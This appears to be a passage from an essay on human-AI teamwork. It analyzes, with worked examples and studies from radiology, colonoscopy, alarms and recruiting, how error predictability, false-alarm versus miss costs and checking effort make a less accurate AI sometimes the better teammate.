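Bansal and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency stochasticity, and it makes an error region hard to learn. If a model reads one neon sign correctly and misreads a similar one, the user can predict little about the second answer from the first. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

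The errors do have a coarser pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. For the best models, though, an easily remembered rule like "be careful with pictures" may not help much. If half the questions involved pictures, a model that was 97% accurate overall and made 73% of its errors on picture questions would still get about 96% of those right, compared with 98% of the others. A user would treat the two groups differently only if their threshold for accepting an answer lay between those two figures.

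The exam can't show how common unpredictable errors are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for errors that people don't expect. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and a failure would seem absurd for such a capable model.

A rule about where models fail can also go out of date quickly. On SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, the human score is 83.7%, based on nine people. The SimpleBench website once said this was higher than the score of every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since crossed that claim out. A user who still distrusts models on such questions may now be doing work she could leave to the AI.

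Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives reasons to doubt that further progress will make the errors more even. In his model, an AI knows the right answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. He compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of her time on the long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If she needs spans under 6 meters to be safe, the average of 5 is misleading.

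Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but she still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. Similarly, a larger AI in this model makes smaller errors everywhere, but the errors stay just as uneven relative to their average, because Gans assumes that making an AI larger adds knowledge at random points along the line. A developer who used new training data to fill the widest gaps would make the errors more even, and Gans finds that this becomes relatively more worthwhile as AIs grow.

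His model also implies that an AI can be the better teammate even if its average error is more than twice as large. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, not using the AI is worth 0, and the tolerable error is the level at which using the AI is also worth 0. One AI's average error is 0.9 times the tolerable level, but the user can't see where its errors are large, so she uses it for everything and gains 0.10 per task. Another AI's average error is twice the tolerable level, but she can see how large its error will be on each task. By Gans's formula, she gains 0.18 per task, because she uses it only where its error is below the tolerable level.

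This advantage shrinks as models improve. If an AI's average error is only a third of the tolerable level, using it without predicting its errors is worth 0.67 per task, and predicting them adds only 0.01. Predictability then matters mainly for decisions where even small errors are intolerable.

Gans's second user knows the AI's errors perfectly, but real users have to learn them through experience. Gans finds that even a sophisticated learner does this slowly when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. That agrees with what Bansal and colleagues observed when they added features to the game or made Marvin's errors more random. There is little direct evidence on how users cope with the errors of current models. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors study, few researchers have compared different patterns of AI errors.

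In the bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues, some participants saw the AI tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others saw it fail on the most complex ones. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more because they are more surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

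Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors as long as it is clear. People rely without hesitation on a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, both patterns were about equally easy to notice. But an average bid doesn't show whether people had learned the pattern, because someone who had learned it would bid more for the diagrams the tool could draw and less for the others, which might leave her average unchanged.

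## Errors that differ in cost

A missed cancer can kill a patient, while a false alarm may take two minutes of a radiologist's time and cause the patient some worry, but standalone accuracy counts each as one error. A person who looks only at the cases an AI flags can correct any false alarm, but she won't see the cases it missed. An AI can therefore make more errors than another, in no pattern that anyone could learn, and still be the better teammate if most of those errors are false alarms that the person catches.

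### More errors, but cheaper ones

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, for example patients with a tumor. The person checks every case the AI flags, always decides those correctly, and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. Models P and Q are hypothetical.

| Over 1,000 cases | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 95 |
| Standalone accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Flagged cases the person checks | 70 | 190 |
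| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 5 |

Q makes twice as many errors as P, but the person catches 95 of Q's 100 errors. Switching from P to Q adds 120 checks and prevents 35 misses, so Q is the better teammate whenever a miss lowers utility more than 120/35 (about 3.4) checks do. With an error penalty β of 1 and a checking cost of 0.1, a miss lowers utility as much as 20 checks do, and team utility is 0.913 with P and 0.971 with Q.

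For the general rule, let h be the cost of a miss measured in checks. The team's total cost is then h times the number of misses, plus the number of flags. Suppose the second model avoids Δm of the first model's misses but raises Δf more false alarms. It adds Δm + Δf flags, because the person also has to check the positives that it newly catches. It is the better teammate if hΔm > Δm + Δf, or

h > 1 + Δf/Δm.

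The second model is less accurate if Δf is larger than Δm. An inversion therefore requires Δf/Δm to lie between 1 and h − 1, which is possible only if a miss costs more than two checks.

The break-even point rises steeply when positives are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were positive and both models kept their detection and false-alarm rates, Q would catch 3.5 more positives than P on average but raise 93.5 more false alarms. Q would be worthwhile only if preventing a miss justified about 28 extra checks.

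### The best cut-off for a detector that a person watches

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this problem in automatic monitors that alert a human operator, as in cockpits and power plant control rooms. Such a monitor raises the alarm when the strength of the evidence reaches a cut-off. Designers usually chose the cut-off that gave the monitor itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods modeled the monitor and the operator as two observers with noisy, partly overlapping evidence, and showed that this cut-off does not give the best joint performance. They found that designers could gain a lot by adjusting it to the operator's workload.

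The costs in the P and Q example give a simple version of this result. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it costs one check and leaving it unflagged costs ph checks on average, where h is the cost of a miss, so flagging is better when p is above 1/h. A detector that works alone and is judged by its accuracy should flag a case only when p is above 1/2. If a miss costs 20 checks, having a person check the flags lowers the best cut-off from 50% to 5%.

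This calculation assumes that every check is equally burdensome and that the person responds to every alarm. A busy operator may have to neglect something more important to make the 190th check, and she may stop responding well before that. The people who set the cut-off don't always bear this burden. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), hospital staff who oversee alerts reported that their safety leadership worried most about an alert failing to fire. Clinicians who received the alerts said so many were false that they ended up overriding most alerts, including appropriate ones.

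### When people stop responding to alarms

If the person checks only 80% of Q's flags, chosen at random, a miss has to be about 5 times as bad as a check, instead of 3.4 times, for Q to beat P. If she checks less than about 63% of them, she finds fewer positives than she would by checking all of P's flags, and she does more checks, so Q is the worse teammate however bad a miss is.

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving things alone when it is silent. The distinction came out of an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and Meyer developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). An ideal user's compliance depends only on how often alarms are right, and her reliance only on how often silence is right. She should therefore trust Q's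 alarms less than P's (50% are right, compared with 86%) but trust Q's silence more (it is right 99.4% of the time, compared with 95.7%).

Real users don't keep compliance and reliance separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and students had to report each of these failures as fast as they could. One group had no aid, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. Students with the imperfect alarms knew which kind of error to expect. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other missed 32 failures but never gave a false alarm.

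| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The false alarms did more damage than the misses. Students who had heard many false alarms responded slowly even to correct ones, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse than unaided students before any alarm had sounded. Their alarm had no misses, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent, but they seem to have done so anyway.

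Both assumptions in the P and Q example failed here. Students accepted 35% of the false alarms instead of clearing them, and they caught 95% of the failures that the other alarm missed. The 95% figure is unlikely to apply to P. People learn to watch the gauge constantly when an alarm misses four failures in five, but a person using P would have to go through 930 unflagged cases to find 40 positives.

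False alarms might weaken reliance simply because people notice them more than misses. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. The students saw a red or green cue before each image and learned the right answer afterward, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. Students relied on the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time but ignored them when red cues were right only 75% of the time, although green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Lowering the reliability of the green cues from 95% to 75% had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones.

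Experiments that use students and artificial tasks may make false alarms seem more harmful than they are. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which false alarms and misses reduced trust about equally when both were easy to recognize as errors. The paper also suggests that people may judge misses more harshly when the consequences are severe, as when a train fails to detect a person.

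### False alarms from medical AI

Some of the most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an AI draws a green box around possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, followed 3,047 patients of eight experienced doctors. The doctors worked without AI or with one of two systems. Both systems had found every polyp in a set of test videos, but system A had raised 3.3 false alarms per minute and system B 1.2.

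| | No AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in whom doctors found a precancerous polyp | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients with a removal in whom doctors removed only harmless tissue | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

With system A, doctors found precancerous polyps in no more patients than they did without AI, even though the system had missed nothing in the test. Chung and colleagues suspect that its false alarms distracted the doctors or led them to ignore its boxes. However, they did not assign patients at random, and the systems also differed in how quickly they reacted and how long their false alarms stayed on screen. The result shows that a detector's sensitivity on test videos can poorly predict what doctors will find with it. It is not an inversion, because system B was the more accurate of the two.

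Radiologists can also resent false alarms without formally ignoring them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI that flags possible brain bleeds. Only 12 considered its false alarm rate acceptable, and 2 trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. A survey can't show how often they dismissed a correct alarm.

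*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured such dismissals using past mammograms from 45,602 women in Britain's National Health Service. Google's AI replaced the second of two human readers. Pairs of specialists then settled the disputed cases, and at one of the two centers they also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged. Among the cases they reviewed, the AI had flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the specialists cleared 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it within about three years.

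The specialists' review removed most of the AI's apparent benefit in finding cancers earlier. The first reader or the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that would appear between screenings, but only 9% remained flagged after the review, close to the 6% for two human readers. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had not marked the cancer, so those alarms were right only by luck. The overruled cases also contained more than twice as many false marks as cancer cases in general, which may have made the correct marks less convincing.

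A correct alarm helps only if the person can confirm it. If she confirms a share d of the extra positives that a more sensitive model catches, the inequality becomes h > (1 + Δf/Δm)/d. If she could confirm only a quarter of the 35 extra positives that Q catches, a miss would have to be as bad as about 14 checks, instead of 3.4, for Q to be the better teammate.

Less experienced people may instead believe false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without an AI's marks. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of ratings in which inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious fell from 63% to 23%. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. A sensitive cut-off that suits a specialist could therefore lead a trainee to order many unnecessary tests.

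Accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses can be very favorable when alarms are rare and easy to check. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German program in which an AI alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women screened with the AI, radiologists saw this alert for 2,233, fewer than one in a hundred. They accepted it for 1,077, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women.

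That is about 11 alerts per cancer. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read a mammogram with an alert and 30 seconds to read one that the AI had left unclassified. If each alert added those 69 seconds, radiologists spent roughly 13 extra minutes per cancer. The full burden was higher, because the program also recalled 337 women whose accepted alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

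### One model at two cut-offs, or two models

P and Q could be the same model with different cut-offs. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports on an AI that detected 282 of 318 cancers at the developer's recommended cut-off, and 293 at a lower one that matched the specificity of human readers. If P and Q are related in this way, neither is a less accurate model. The problem is that accuracy was measured at a cut-off that doesn't suit the team, and moving the cut-off fixes it.

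The user may be unable to change the cut-off. The AI in the British study showed radiologists the marks above its cut-off but not the scores behind them, so they couldn't lower it themselves. For such a user, P and Q are different teammates even if the developer could turn one into the other by changing a single setting.

In other cases, changing one model's cut-off can't make it perform like the other, because lowering a cut-off reduces misses but adds false alarms. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) compared two products for finding lung nodules. One found 89% of them with 5.3 false alarms per scan, and the other found 80% with 8.0. The first is better on both counts, so a buyer doesn't have to trade misses against false alarms.

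A real conflict arises when each model is better over part of the range. Suppose P can't distinguish its 40 missed positives from the 890 negatives it leaves unflagged. To catch 35 of those positives by lowering its cut-off, it would have to flag about 814 more cases, and its false alarms would rise from 10 to about 789. Suppose also that Q can't rank cases within either its flagged or its unflagged group. Then no cut-off makes Q more than 90% accurate.

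P is now the more accurate model even when each developer chooses the cut-off that maximizes accuracy. If they instead choose the cut-off that is best for the team, Q is still the better teammate whenever a miss is between 3.4 and 162 times as bad as a check. Above that range, the team does best to check every case, whichever model it uses.

A buyer can detect such a conflict by comparing how many positives each model catches when both flag the same number of cases. At 70 flags, P catches 60 positives and Q catches about 35. At 190 flags, P catches about 65 and Q catches 95.

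## The cost of checking and how much people check

In the example of P and Q, every check took the same effort, and the person checked every case the AI flagged. Real models differ in how long their answers take to verify. One may give three clear steps where another gives a page of dense reasoning. A person who has rarely caught an AI in a mistake may also stop looking for mistakes. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better teammate if its answers are quicker to verify, or if its mistakes are frequent enough that the person keeps checking.

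### What an easily checked answer is worth

Suppose a person checks every answer, always notices if it is wrong, and then does the task correctly herself. All her final decisions are right whichever model she uses, so the error penalty β doesn't matter and the models differ only in how much of her time they take. With the checking cost and the solving cost λ both in minutes, her average time per case is

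checking cost + (1 − accuracy) × λ.

A less accurate model is therefore the better teammate if it saves more checking time than the accuracy gap multiplied by λ. If the task takes 30 minutes to do alone, ten points of accuracy offset three minutes of checking. With a model that is 90% accurate and takes 10 minutes to check, a person spends an average of 10 + 3 = 13 minutes per case. With one that is 80% accurate and takes 5 minutes to check, she spends 5 + 6 = 11. The more accurate model is better only if the task takes longer than 50 minutes to do alone.

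A developer should give up more accuracy for easier checking when there is more checking time to save. For the half-hour sudoku that takes a minute to check, even eliminating the checking time would make up for losing only 3.3 points of accuracy. For a diagnosis that takes 30 minutes to make and 24 to verify, halving the checking time would make up for losing 40 points. The AI saves time only if checking takes less than its accuracy times λ, the time the person needs to do the task alone. For the diagnosis, that limit is 24 minutes if the AI is 80% accurate.

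Real checks miss some errors. Each point of accuracy then reduces the person's loss by more, because an error she misses adds 1 + β to it instead of λ. But clear answers can make errors easier to spot. Suppose β is 9, λ is 0.5 and two models take equally long to check. One is 95% accurate, but the person catches only half of its errors. The other is 90% accurate, and she catches nine in ten. Her final decisions are wrong 2.5% of the time with the first model and 1% of the time with the second. Her average loss, including the cases she has to redo, is 0.26 with the first and 0.15 with the second.

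Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller model could check. Training only for right answers had made solutions harder for people to verify in limited time. Training for checkability made them easier to verify, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right. For problems like these, the loss of accuracy is hard to justify by time saved. If a problem takes two minutes to solve, a model that is ten percentage points less accurate must save 12 seconds of checking per problem to make up for it. Giving up accuracy for easier checking could be worthwhile for a proof or a long program.

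The cost of a check also depends on what else needs the person's attention. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore, verify or trust a research paper. The author's reputation is the probability that the paper is correct. Suppose using a correct result gains a reader 1, using a wrong one loses 2, and verifying costs 0.2. Readers then ignore papers by authors with a reputation below 20%, verify those between 20% and 90%, and trust those above 90%.

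AI lets authors write far more papers, but readers have no more attention, so verifying one paper means not verifying another, and the effective cost of verifying rises. At a cost of 0.5, readers verify only authors between 50% and 75%, and at two thirds they verify nobody. In this model, the trend reverses if AI lowers the cost of verifying faster than the cost of writing. Some evidence suggests that reputation already affects how readers judge a paper. In an experiment that Kuhle cites, 65% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only the junior author's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 23% when they saw only the name of the other author, a Nobel laureate.

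### Why people check a better AI less

Suppose a worker decides for herself whether to check. A check lowers her payoff by 0.5 and finds and fixes 90% of the AI's errors. A wrong final decision lowers her payoff by 10 compared with a right one, and lowers the organization's by 100. The organization also counts the time she spends checking.

Each check reduces the worker's expected loss from errors by 9 times the AI's error rate. She checks only when this reduction is more than 0.5, which requires an error rate above about 5.6%, or accuracy below about 94.4%.

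| AI's accuracy | Does she check? | Wrong final decisions | Worker's loss per case | Organization's loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 1.0% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 94% | yes | 0.6% | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 95% | no | 5.0% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 97% | no | 3.0% | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 98.9% | no | 1.1% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 99.5% | no | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Upgrading the AI from 94% to 97% accuracy halves its errors but leads to five times as many wrong final decisions. Without checks, an AI must be 98.9% accurate for the organization to do as well as it did with the 94% accurate AI.

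The worker is better off with every upgrade. A more accurate AI can hurt the organization only because her payoff differs from the organization's, since an ideal user with the team's payoff can't do worse with the better AI. If she bore the full loss of 100, she would keep checking until the AI was 99.4% accurate, and the organization's loss with the 97% AI would be 0.8.

Even with shared payoffs, a more accurate AI can be worse for her if her attention lapses when errors are rare, because her own checks become less informative. She sees one error in about 33 cases with a 97% accurate AI, and one in 1,000 with a 99.9% accurate AI. Suppose she checks every answer from the 97% AI but now catches only half of its errors. Then 1.5% of final decisions are wrong and the organization loses 2.0 per case, compared with 1.1 for the 94% AI, however much she cares about the result. To keep wrong decisions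 at the earlier 0.6%, she would have to catch 80% of the errors.

The errors often come without warning, so she can't always save her attention for suspicious cases. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, modern AI tools tend to fail rarely but unpredictably.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question on checking, about 75% said they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. That figure could include people who check only one answer in fifty, and the survey didn't test whether people check less when a model is more accurate.

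### Models in which effort falls

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models how an AI's quality affects an employee's effort. An employer must choose a project, and the AI finds the best one with probability E. If the AI fails, the employer relies on an employee, who finds the best project with a probability equal to her effort. In one version, finding the project adds 1 to her payoff, and her effort reduces her payoff by half the square of that effort.

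Her work is useful only when the AI fails, so her best effort is 1 − E. If she and the employer agree on which project is best, the employer gets it with probability

E + (1 − E)².

The employer's payoff is 1 without an AI and 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time. Only a perfect AI brings it back to 1. The employee's payoff, after subtracting the cost of her effort, rises from 0.50 without an AI to 0.625 with the AI that succeeds half the time. Their interests differ only because she alone bears the cost of effort. If the employer's payoff also included that cost in full, it would rise steadily with E, the AI's probability of success.

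The drop depends on how strongly the employee's effort responds to the AI's quality. Athey and colleagues show that the employer always prefers a better AI if the employee's effort changes little or if her goals differ so much from the employer's that her effort is worth little. When effort responds strongly, the employer may choose an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even what they call an "antagonistic" AI, which is biased toward projects the employee dislikes so that she works harder to find a better one first.

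Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar result with what is in effect the accept-or-solve model. A recruiter can decide on a job candidate from the AI's signal alone or, at a cost, be certain of deciding correctly. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so β is 0 and the acceptance threshold is 1 − λ. If half of the candidates are good and λ is 0.2, the formulas give these results.

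| AI's standalone accuracy | Cases decided from the AI's signal alone | Accuracy of final decisions | Team utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 40% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 87.5% | 74% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 96.9% | 94% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

As the AI improves, final accuracy first falls and then rises, which Dell'Acqua proves for this model in general. But utility rises throughout, as it must for an ideal user. A firm that judges recruiters only by their accuracy would therefore mistake a gain for a loss while accuracy is falling, unless errors harm the firm more than they harm the recruiter.

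Effort can also fall in work that has no single right answer. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, 2026) study an AI that sometimes fails to help and a worker who must choose her effort before she knows whether it will help. They show that a more capable AI can lower output even if it fails no more often than a less capable one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that output is x − x²/2, where x is the worker's effort plus the AI's contribution, and effort costs her 0.2 per unit. Alone, she puts in 0.8 and produces 0.48. With an AI that contributes 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise, she cuts her effort to 0.6. Total input still averages 0.8, but it is 1.0 when the AI helps and 0.6 when it doesn't. Output is then 0.50 or 0.42, for an average of 0.46. With a weaker AI that contributes 0.2 half the time, she would produce 0.475 on average. The worker is again better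 off with the stronger AI once she counts the effort she saves.

Aouad and colleagues also consider how skill changes when people put in less effort over a long period. They describe a randomized trial in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on tests of understanding the library and of reading and debugging code. A developer who can't read the code well will also find it harder to check the AI's next answer.

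A better AI can have opposite effects on two workers in the same job. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, workers succeed at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort. A fast worker can't spot the AI's errors at all, and the effort of doing a task reduces her payoff by 1. Handing the task to the AI saves her that effort but lowers her expected gain from success by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 70%, she loses only 0.7 by handing the task over, so she does. Her success rate drops from 75% to 70%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. For a slow worker who had already left everything to the AI, the same improvement raises the institution's utility from 4.9 to 6.2.

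Over a narrow range, training people to check better can backfire in the same way. If the fast worker learns to spot errors just well enough to make the 65% AI worth using for her, she saves effort, but her success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, a slight loss for the institution.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to judge candidates only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's math, so the experimenter knew which decisions were right. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was about 85% accurate, one about 75% accurate, or no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was and practiced with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32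 that counted.

Professional recruiters doing a familiar task made less accurate decisions with an AI that was 85% accurate than others did with one that was 75% accurate. The group with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, opened more of the information and was less likely to follow the recommendation automatically. They also got better at working with their AI over time.

It is less clear that inattention caused the recruiters with the better AI to fall behind. A recruiter who accepted every answer from the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time, so her group could do worse than the other only if the other group got above 85% by adding its own work, or if her group overruled the AI and lowered its accuracy. Collins (2024) raises the second possibility in the subtitle of *Human-AI collaboration*, where he asks whether the team is better off when the human is asleep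 at the wheel.

The results for experienced recruiters suggest that overruling the AI played some part. These recruiters drove the overall effect, gaining from the weaker AI and doing worse than inexperienced recruiters with the better one. Their habit of relying on their own judgment also hurt them with the perfect AI, which nobody could improve on.

The two imperfect AIs may also have differed in more than accuracy. The better one was the best algorithm from an earlier project with about 400 software engineers, and the weaker one combined two middling algorithms from the same project. The weaker AI's errors may have been easier to notice, which would also have helped its users. The comparison also leaves out the effort of checking. The recruiters earned an hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. If the bonus rose evenly over the 32 applications that counted, one more right decision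 was worth about 63 cents to the recruiter. A bad hire costs a company far more, so recruiters and employers could reasonably disagree about how much effort to put in.

### Too little checking or too much overruling

Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap" in clinical studies, which would be further evidence if doctors really did correct strong AIs less. In all seven studies, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Their published counts let readers calculate how often clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right.

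| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Wrong answers given up for right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
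| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

In the first four studies, the AI did better than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI. The teams fell short mainly because clinicians rejected good advice. Across the four studies, clinicians switched in only 34% of the 2,016 decisions in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept 85% to 91% of their right answers, at least as large a share as in most of the other studies.

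So the figures are weak evidence that people check strong AIs less. The procedure also made reduced checking unlikely, because clinicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI.

Others have found the same problem with very reliable systems. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone because people undermine it. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on highly reliable decision aids by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey for the point that differences between the person and the AI matter more to a team than overall accuracy.

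Overruling a good AI too often isn't enough to make a less accurate AI the better teammate. Suppose a person wrongly overrules 5% of an AI's right answers and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. She lowers accuracy from 97% to 94% with one AI and raises it from 80% to 88% with another. The more accurate AI is still the better teammate, although its lead shrinks from 17 points to 6. If her rates are the same with both AIs, the order can reverse only if the share of wrong answers she corrects is larger than the share of right answers she leaves alone. Otherwise, a reversal requires her to behave differently with the more accurate AI, as the recruiters apparently did.

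### Keeping people checking

An organization that loses from unchecked errors has better options than buying a weaker AI. The most obvious is to make errors matter more to the worker, but this becomes expensive as the AI improves. In the worked example, the worker checks a 97% accurate AI only if she loses at least 18.5 from an error. This threshold rises to 56 for a 99% accurate AI and 556 for a 99.9% accurate one.

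More reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it, according to Wharton's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Aouad and colleagues note that the employer in Bastani and Cachon's model may therefore prefer a less reliable AI.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. A worker paid for each right answer gains from effort only when the AI is wrong. In a simple case, the share of the AI's errors she catches equals her effort, and the cost of that effort to her, in the same units as the payment, is half its square. She then chooses an effort equal to the payment times the AI's error rate. To have her catch half of the errors, the employer must pay 10 per right answer if the AI errs in 5% of cases, 50 if it errs in 1%, and 500 if it errs in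 0.1%, although the effort costs her only 0.125 per case.

Yin and colleagues show that under more elaborate rules, the necessary pay still grows without limit, though possibly much more slowly, as long as pay depends only on which answers are right. Their result covers random audits, bonuses for reaching a target, and pay for agreeing with other workers.

The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. An employer who could fine workers would not face the same cost. In the simple case with a 1% error rate, a fine of 50 for each wrong answer would also make the worker catch half of the errors, and the fines would average only 0.25 per case. Few employees would accept a job in which one missed error could bring a fine worth 400 times their effort on a case.

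**Planted errors.** Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately make the AI's answer wrong on some tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. In the simple case, the worker's effort equals the share of planted tasks times the bonus, whatever the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each correction, she catches half of the errors, and the bonuses average 0.25 per task.

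In the earlier example, suppose the organization plants errors in 3% of the answers from the 97% AI, and the worker loses the same 10 for missing one as for missing a real error. Only 94.1% of the answers she sees are now right, just below her limit of 94.4%, so she checks all of them. The organization's loss falls from 3.0 to about 0.8 per case. This is less than the 1.1 it would lose with the 94% AI, because she checks just as carefully and the 97% AI makes fewer real errors.

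The employer must know the right answers to the planted tasks, and workers must not be able to tell which tasks are planted. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers slightly or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes look more natural but are in limited supply.

An organization that can see whether a worker has checked an answer can pay her for checking. With the 97%-accurate AI, a check costs the worker 0.5 and saves her 0.27, so a payment of slightly more than 0.23 would be enough to make checking worthwhile for her. The organization would then lose about 1.03 per case, including the payment. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards increase the number of workers who check and reduce the number whose work gets worse with AI. However, it is easier to see whether a worker has opened a document than whether she has read it carefully.

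*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the accept-or-solve model with a bonus for each case that a person solves correctly herself. A bonus of λ/a, where a is her own accuracy, cancels the effect of her effort and raises her acceptance threshold to a. This threshold is right if the employer doesn't care about her effort, but too high if effort counts. In the first worked example, the bonus would raise the threshold from 0.75 to 1, so she would solve every case herself and team utility with M2 would fall from 0.70 to 0.50.

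Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

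| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

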